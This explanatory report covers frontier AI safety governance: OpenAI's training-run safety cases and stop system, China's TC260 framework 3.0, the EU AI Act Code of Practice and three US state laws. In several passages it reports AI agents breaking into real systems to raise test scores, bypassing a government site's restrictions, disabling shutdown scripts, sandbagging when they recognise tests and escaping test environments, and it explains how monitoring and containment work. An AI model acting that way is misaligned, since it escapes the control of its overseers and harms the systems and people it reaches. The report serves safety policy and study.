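| Internal use | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Staff need the model to work with real code and data |
| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale | Many strangers can use the model, and some will attack it |

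During research, work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that staff can also use to stop models. The system connects to all the work in which OpenAI runs models for research, and it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down.

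That last feature addresses the type of failure that happened in September. If an ordinary off switch breaks, the run continues. With Control Room, a fault should interrupt research. But frequent faults would give staff a reason to ask for exceptions.

The 35-second figure covers only the time after someone decides to act. The table adds the August targets for detecting a problem and deciding what to do, and is based on the assumption that an agent takes one action every ten seconds.

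| Step | Time allowed | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an alert after the system picks up a concern | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Decide whether it is a false alarm | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Stop the output | 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |

The final step takes about 1% of the total time. An automatic stop saves much more time than a faster switch would, because nobody has to decide. But it works only for events a company can define in advance, such as contact with the internet. Stopping a model's output also does not stop a program the model has already started on another company's server.

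### How a safety case works

In September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for showing that a run is safe enough to continue. It called for structured documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run goes ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

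A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument. Suppose a warehouse manager claims that a shelf can safely hold 500 kilograms. The evidence is a test in which an identical shelf held 1,000 kilograms. The argument is that this shelf has the same design and nothing has weakened it. If a lift truck has dented one of the posts, the test result is still accurate, but the argument fails.

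*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds two other parts: the scope, which specifies the system and setting the case covers, and the objectives, which specify how safe the system has to be. Without them, a company could use evidence about a model with no internet access to justify giving it access, or decide what counts as safe after seeing the results.

Most safety cases concern a system that somebody wants to deploy, but OpenAI is using them earlier, while the model is still in training. The model keeps changing during training, so evidence from the first week may not apply in the fourth.

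### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* divides the guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigations. 卜 describes them in detail in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

The technical safeguards cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, people and automated systems review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could exploit to get a high score without doing the work. Developers also track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. For containment, they secure the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, repeatedly attack them to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

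Much of the activity in the July incident came from agents stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An engineer could apply this by including some impossible tasks in the training set and rewarding models for reporting that they cannot do them.

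The guidelines call for a monitoring system that catches as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, and for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause alone would not have helped on 20 September, because someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes. A better rule would keep the countdown running until someone resolves the alert or stops the run.

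The operational part begins with a dissent report. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews.

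Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote would. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the same commercial pressure could affect them all. The guidelines partly address this by giving auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access to the case. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw.

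### A short case for one training run

Suppose the company with the coding model wants to continue a reinforcement learning run for 30 days. Its safety case covers one model on one offline group of machines. The objective is to keep the chance that the model escapes and causes serious harm to at most one in 10,000 over those 30 days. The case needs three supporting claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
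|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try to break out | Training rewards it for keeping to its task and stopping when it cannot finish | Alignment tests and records of its behaviour earlier in the run | Good evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test |
| If it tries, the environment will probably hold | The machines have no internet connection, and several barriers would have to fail | Network records and a red team's failed attempts to break out | The number of serious flaws that nobody has found |
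| If it gets out, the company will stop it before it does serious harm | Monitors check its actions, and staff can stop the run quickly | Staged escapes and timed drills | Enough real escapes to test the monitor on, and a reliable estimate of how fast the model could do harm |

To use invented numbers, the company might estimate a 20% chance of an attempt, a 1% chance that containment fails, and a 5% chance that the company does not stop the model in time. Multiplying these gives one in 10,000, so the case just meets its objective.

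To support the second number with 95% confidence, the company would need to see about 300 realistic break-in attempts all fail. To support the third, it would need to catch about 60 escapes in a row. If containment is good, there will be very few real escapes, so the company would have to stage them. The monitor might then do well against the staged escapes but miss a real one that looks different.

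A dissenting colleague could also object to the multiplication, because a model capable enough to get past the containment may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor. If the company failed to stop 50% of such models in time, rather than 5%, the overall risk would be one in 1,000, ten times the limit. As with the two filters, the company would have to test the containment and the monitor together.

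The first number is the hardest to support. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses each method's limits. Fixed tests mostly measure known risks, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Monitoring can show what a model has done, but not what it would do in a situation that has never arisen. Using all three methods is sensible, but together they do not justify 20% rather than 5% or 60%.

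The colleague might therefore recommend a seven-day extension instead of a 30-day one, with new tests before the next extension. The evidence would still have gaps, but this would limit how much the model could change before someone reviewed it again.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each higher level of capability. Aircraft engineers can reuse much of what they know about a part when they put it in a new plane, but AI developers have less reason to assume that a safeguard tested on one model will work on a more capable successor.

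The fictional case at least has an objective for judging the evidence. The Preparedness Framework defined how large a harm had to be to count as severe, but it set no numerical limit on the acceptable probability of such harm. Two reviewers could agree that a run had a one in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm and still disagree about whether that was acceptable.

### Learning from incidents

The third part of the guidelines could gradually supply some of the missing evidence. After a serious incident, researchers should look for its causes by removing or rerunning parts of the training and comparing the results. For example, they could train a copy of the model without a suspect group of tasks and see whether it still tries to get around its restrictions. Staff should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records and samples of the model's behaviour.

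OpenAI should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report. If the model generated training data for other models or graded them, it could have passed its faults on to them. In July, OpenAI locked away the research model's parameters, but that would not undo any influence it had already had on other models.

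卜 reports that OpenAI also wants companies to publish their findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. Public reports would help other developers build the accident history that AI lacks. OpenAI's record on prompt notice is mixed. It linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. But TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September.

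## China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a Chinese national standards committee, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It is the latest version of the committee's guidance for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote rules for their own models. China's Standardization Administration formed TC260, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024).

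The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided work on the framework. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a CAC technical centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Research among the drafters, along with other research institutes and companies.

### A yardstick without legal force

The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing companies. Wen also expects companies that adopt its recommendations to win more trust from users.

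If an AI agent leaked a company's customer records, a regulator could compare the company's safeguards with those the framework recommends, even if no law required them. This gives companies a reason to follow the framework, but they cannot be sure in advance which recommendations a regulator will treat as important.

TC260 has released a new version of the framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI through these yearly updates while holding back on new binding rules.

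### What changed between versions

Wen says that version 1.0 focused on risks inherent in AI and risks in its use, and that version 2.0 added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also notes version 2.0's new principles for grading risks.

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | The basic list of risks, technical measures and safety guidelines |
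| 2.0 (September 2025) | Effects on society, principles for grading risks and for trustworthy AI, and a governance principle on preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Separate entries for AI agents and for embodied AI, such as robots |

The framework included severe risks before 2026. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that TC260 had already named two of the dangers that concern Western companies: help with engineering weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves without permission.

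By version 3.0, TC260 was describing some of the dangers as things that had already happened. In the preface, it also warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether they can still predict and control it. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses this warning alongside recent incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

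### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use or misuse it, and secondary risks are its effects on society. For example, a coding model inventing a nonexistent software function is an inherent risk, a criminal using the model to attack a bank is an application risk, and programmers losing their jobs is a secondary risk.

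The chapter on technical countermeasures has one section for each class of risk. The governance chapter instead has sections on overall policy, governance capacity, regulatory sandboxes, safety management and building consensus. (A regulatory sandbox lets companies try new products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. It is different from the isolated environment in which engineers test a model.) An engineer can go straight from a risk to the matching technical section, but has to work out which governance measures also apply.

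This classification does not rank risks by severity. The list of inherent model risks includes both ordinary factual errors and models that deceive their testers. Under another inherent risk, TC260 complains that some countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A company could prepare for that by finding other suppliers, but it is a different problem from an AI system escaping human control.

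### Following loss of control through the framework

Loss of control appears in all three risk classes. Among the inherent risks, TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test, and broke into real systems to raise their test scores. The last example matches OpenAI's July incident, though TC260 does not name OpenAI there.

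The application risks include an agent launching a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate goal, and the secondary risks include AI escaping human control altogether.

In discussing autonomous attacks, TC260 identifies three weaknesses that can let faulty reasoning turn into real actions, and each suggests a safeguard: poor constraints on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and poor real-time monitoring.

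| Safeguard | What an engineer would still have to decide | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on behaviour | Which actions to forbid, and how to train the model to avoid them | Test results, though the model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Isolation | Which networks, files and programs the model can reach | Network settings, and whether a red team can break out |
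| Real-time monitoring | Which events raise an alert, who responds and how quickly | The time from a staged escape to the moment someone stops the model |

"Real-time monitoring" is more useful to an engineer than "prevent loss of control" because it names a mechanism. But two companies could both claim to have real-time monitoring even if one stops an agent within a minute and the other takes three hours. An outsider would have to run a drill to tell them apart, and would need a time limit to decide whether either had passed.

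The matching governance principle sets a broad duty to keep AI under human control at all times through laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, describes the checks in more practical terms in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. Li also wants the tests to change as the technology does.

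Outside checks matter especially for loss of control, because a company that has not noticed its model escaping will not report it in a self-assessment. Yet Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told the same broadcaster that compliance testing still has gaps. Wang said China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check how well safety guardrails work.

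Assessors may also have too many models to test thoroughly. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. If a thorough assessment took one team two weeks (an invented figure), 20 teams would need about two years to assess 1,000 models once, so they would have to start with the most dangerous ones.

### Cyberattacks, weapons and open models

In its entries on cyberattacks, TC260 says that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that it helps attackers adapt faster than defences built on fixed rules can respond.

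The right countermeasure depends partly on whether a model's parameters are public. TC260 notes that outsiders find it hard to audit a private model's safeguards, while users of a public model may be able to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy. This also applies to models that could help someone make a weapon.

Misuse of open models is a pressing problem in China, where companies have openly released many of their best models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found version 2.0's countermeasure for this misuse unsatisfying. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (华侨网, 2026) reports that, for version 3.0, TC260 has specified what people may not do when they download and use open models.

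A developer can easily copy such prohibitions into a model's licence, and an outsider can check that they are there. But neither can see what a user does with the model on a private computer, and a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal planning a cyberattack.

Developers have more control before they publish a model's parameters, when they can still leave cyberattack material out of the training data. Engineers can carry out this measure, and outsiders can check its effect by testing the published model's hacking ability.

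### Grading the risks

Assessors would need a way to decide which systems to examine first. TC260's grading principles, in the first appendix, are based on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. Developers and regulators then match the safeguards to the level of risk.

Suppose the coding company has two products. One suggests single lines of code to five million programmers. The other is an unreleased agent that can find and exploit software flaws, and only ten employees use it. The first rates higher on scale and the second on intelligence. If assessors averaged each product's ratings, both products might end up in the middle. If they instead took the highest rating, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in their workbook, the agent's overall rating would reflect its hacking ability.

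OpenAI's research model in the July incident had no public users, so intelligence was the criterion most likely to reveal the danger. OpenAI had underestimated the model's intelligence.

The criteria are easier to apply than an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since an auditor can count a product's users. But none of them covers how well the safeguards work, so two systems could receive the same grade even if one had strong isolation and the other had none. The grade therefore indicates how much protection a system needs, not how much risk remains after safeguards are applied.

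### Managing the risks of agents

The second appendix is a risk management framework for agents and is longer than the chapter on technical countermeasures. TC260 divides agent risks into those involving permissions, planning, tools and memory.

A separate industry guide from June 2026 sets requirements for similar problems. According to its own June report, the website 新华网 wrote the guide with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, and other organisations. The table pairs TC260's four risks with safeguards from the guide.

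| Agent risk in version 3.0 | Example for a coding agent | Safeguard in the industry guide |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of identity or permissions | It uses an administrator's account to open the payroll system | The fewest permissions the task needs |
| Faulty reasoning or planning | It deletes a customer's database to clear an error | Human review of dangerous actions |
| Compromised tools | A malicious plug-in feeds it false information | A gateway that controls access to tools |
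| Corrupted or stolen memory | An attacker plants a false instruction for it to find later | Separate sessions, encryption and protection against tampering |

These safeguards are specific enough for an engineer to start implementing, and the guide includes ways to check them, such as reviewing settings and trying to break in. For example, a tester could try to change the agent's memory and see whether the change persists. Xinhua, which helped write the guide, has a commercial interest in some of its advice, because the guide promotes Xinhua's news archive as a trustworthy source for agents.

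The guide grades an assistant's protection on a scale from L1 to L5, where L5 is the best protected. The Berkeley agent profile uses similar labels to grade independence, so its L5 is the most independent agent.

Forkast reports that another set of Chinese rules requires developers to sort an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent can make alone. The coding company might let its agent run tests freely, require permission before it installs a fix, and leave the deletion of a database to the customer. An outsider could check this by asking the agent to delete a database and seeing whether the software stops it. The rule helps less if users approve every request without reading it.

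### Whether developers follow it

Chinese companies have taken several steps that fit the framework. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, has covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat to earn rewards. But these steps are only weak evidence that the framework changed companies' behaviour. Concordia reported the staged release four days before version 3.0 came out, and companies may have their own reasons for improving safety.

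Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a CAICT report that found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT gave loss of control only a medium-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. That judgement looks less sound after the incidents of 2026. It also shows how giving likelihood a lot of weight can lower the priority of a catastrophic risk.

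CAICT's published tests have sometimes covered less than it planned. Its safety benchmark was meant to test models for power-seeking, but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the first update of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or invented facts.

More detailed standards could make compliance easier to check. In May 2026, TC260's AI safety working group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with representatives from more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If the standards include tests and pass marks, a company will find it harder to claim compliance with the framework without changing its practices.

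### Measuring frontier risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a separate framework for frontier models that puts more weight on measurement. It requires developers to test for extremely dangerous abilities before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. That requirement gives engineers a clearer order of work than a general instruction to manage risk throughout a model's life.

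Concordia also evaluates models independently and publishes the results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

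Developers can learn from TC260's list of risks that models may evade control, but they need repeated measurements like these to tell whether the problem is getting worse and whether safeguards are keeping up. They could use Concordia's indices as key risk indicators and tie if-then commitments to them, such as keeping a model's parameters private if the model crosses a threshold.

The indices are not probabilities, so a threefold rise does not mean that a catastrophe is three times as likely. Their accuracy also depends on models showing their real abilities in tests, and TC260 warns that some models hide them. The timing of tests matters too, especially in China, where companies publish so many models. If an outside group first tests an open model after its release and finds that it has crossed a threshold, the developer can no longer recall the copies.

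## European and American laws that require a risk-management process

China's framework is guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark. The European Union and three US states have gone further, with laws that require the largest AI developers to manage severe risks or at least to publish how they do it. These laws mostly leave the technical content to the developers, who write down their own thresholds and safeguards and must then follow them.

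The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The American laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its main duties for another year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

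### Which developers and risks the laws cover

All four laws regulate developers based on how much computing power went into their models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities. The three state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

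Suppose the company with the coding model used 2 × 10²⁴ operations for its current model and wants to increase this a hundredfold in five steps, each about 2.5 times the last. The model it trains at the second step would use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and come under the EU's rules. Only the fifth model would exceed the states' threshold. But if the five steps were pauses in a single training run, the state laws would apply to the company from the start, because they cover anyone who has begun training and intends to reach the threshold.

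The states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

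This leaves out some of the harm that SaferAI modelled. A ransomware gang that directs a model at every step is supervising it, so the attack may not count. Even without supervision, a thousand attacks that each cost a small business $2 million would not count, because no single incident reaches $1 billion.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It gives little detail on how to do so. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with a Safety and Security chapter that covers these duties.

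Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

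By April 2026, the Commission had listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms to which the safety chapter does not apply. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, so they would have to show compliance another way for any model the Act covers.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, write scenarios for each risk and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, but a company may instead describe a risk as "moderate" or place it in a matrix as unlikely and high-impact. The Code therefore requires the risk modelling that SaferAI recommends, except that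 the estimates don't have to be numerical.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

For each of the four named risks, a signatory has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in company policies. At least one tier has to be above the level the current model has reached. The signatory describes which safeguards each tier needs and explains why a model with those safeguards poses an acceptable risk. It also has to estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

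The decision must include a safety margin because tests may underestimate the model, the model may later improve, and attackers might get around the safeguards. Suppose the coding company starts a higher tier at 50% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 45%. If its testers may have missed ten percentage points, the company should prepare for 55% and apply the higher tier's safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

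If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed with the model's development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. None of the state laws requires a company to stop unless the company's own framework includes such a rule.

The company still chooses what risk is acceptable, and the Code does not forbid it from changing its criteria just before a release. A signatory may update its framework whenever it considers this appropriate, as long as it records how and why it did so and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that the Code at least prevents such late changes by making companies set their criteria in advance.

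### Evaluations and model reports

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as dates, amounts of compute or stages of training. The coding company could use the threefold compute steps from the 2022 Berkeley guidance, or larger steps if it justified them.

The full evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Suitable methods include red teaming and experiments that measure how much a model helps people. After release, the company must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, any written reasoning it produces and the version with the fewest safeguards.

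The Code protects these evaluators from retaliation. A company normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of its August risk report.

The company submits the results to the AI Office in a model report, which resembles a safety case. It has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards and describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

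The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples would probably miss rare misbehaviour. If a model did something suspicious in 5% of test runs, five samples would have only about a 23% chance of including an example (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with over 99% for 100 samples. The first five are therefore useful mainly for checking whether a test measured what the company claimed, but the AI Office can ask for more.

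The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material.

### The start of EU enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

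The EU delayed parts of the Act, which raised some doubt about its timetable, but the delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The duties had applied since August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach 12 days before that year ended.

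### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. These include setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, responding to incidents and managing the risks of models that developers use internally. The law does not specify what a good approach would be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

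The law has force because a company must comply with the framework it publishes. If the coding company promises to test its filters every month and then skips a month, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, even though the law itself doesn't say how often filters must be tested.

This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise such as "we may consider testing our filters" is almost impossible to break. A company can also drop a promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to abandon its central commitment to pause.

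Companies also have to publish a report with each new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state the extent to which outsiders took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they explain what kind of information they removed. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

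The provisions on internal use have become more important since the incidents of 2026. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A danger that emerged just after one summary might therefore go unreported for three months, unless it met the definition of a reportable incident.

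SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on its investigation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes two main remaining differences: New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules.

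New York's wording on frameworks is also slightly stronger. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A lawyer could argue that a company has an approach to a problem even if it has done nothing about it yet, but would find it harder to argue that the company is handling it.

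The new office could make the difference matter in practice, because it can consider extra reporting and publication requirements, such as what happened after an incident. Large developers pay for the office and must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, though the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

Illinois adds the most significant new duty. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

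The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material the audit reasonably requires. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, without taking notes or making copies.

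The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This would close one gap in California's approach, because an outside auditor would regularly check whether the company keeps its promises. But the auditor does not have to judge whether those promises are adequate. The coding company could pass the audit by faithfully applying a framework that sets a dangerously high threshold for hacking ability. The audit could also encourage vague promises, since an auditor cannot easily find a deviation from "appropriate safeguards".

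### The four texts by step

The EU column describes the Code of Practice, which adds most of the detail to the AI Act.

| Step | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Assess four named risks and search for others | Describe how the company looks for dangerous capabilities | The same, in detail | The same as California, from 2028 |
| Tolerance | Set measurable tiers and criteria for acceptable risk; do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Set capability thresholds; no duty to define an acceptable risk | The same as California | The same as California, from 2028 |
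| Safeguards | Use safeguards that withstand attacks; meet a stated security goal | Describe safeguards and follow the description | Describe them in detail and follow the description | The same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
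| Outside audit | Outside tests of models and reviews of security, with some exceptions | Describe the use of outside assessors | The same, in detail | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |

The penalties differ even more than the duties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 18 minutes, while an EU fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $900 million. The state penalties could still matter if a company committed many violations or feared the publicity of a lawsuit, but a single state fine is unlikely to make it delay a valuable model.

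The texts differ, but a company does not need to write a separate framework for each. METR (2025) produced a template that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53. Since the Code is more detailed on most points, a company that follows it closely will already have much of what the states require.

### One duty in detail: protecting a model from theft

All four texts deal with the theft of a model's parameters, which would let the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to securing unreleased parameters against unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders. The coding company could write that it limits access to staff who need it and keeps records of who logs in. California could punish it for failing to take these measures, but SB 53 gives no test for whether they are enough.

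In New York, the same company would have to describe its measures in detail, perhaps by explaining how it decides who needs access. In Illinois, starting in 2028, an auditor would check whether it restricts access and keeps the records. Neither state specifies which attackers the measures should stop.

The EU Code comes closest to setting a technical requirement. A signatory first states a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. It then applies the measures listed in an appendix, such as encrypting stored parameters and keeping a register of the devices that hold them. It may replace a listed measure only with another that achieves the same objective. In its model report, it must explain any replacement, how the measures meet the goal, and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's.

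An engineer could build much of a security plan from the Code, but it leaves some important choices to the company, including whether to defend against the most capable states. It also has no equivalent of a cap on the rate of outgoing data, which an inspector could measure. Its security requirements exempt any model less capable than one whose parameters are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

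The reporting rules differ more. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of parameters or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. The state laws count stolen parameters as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the developer might therefore not have to report it under any of the three state laws until someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that includes property damage.

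### Evidence from the first year

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues give the most extensive assessment of how California should put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

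Singer and colleagues list basic choices that California still has to make after a year: which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail is probably the most important, because a lawsuit against a company for breaking its framework will be difficult to win if the state accepts a general description of the company's filters.

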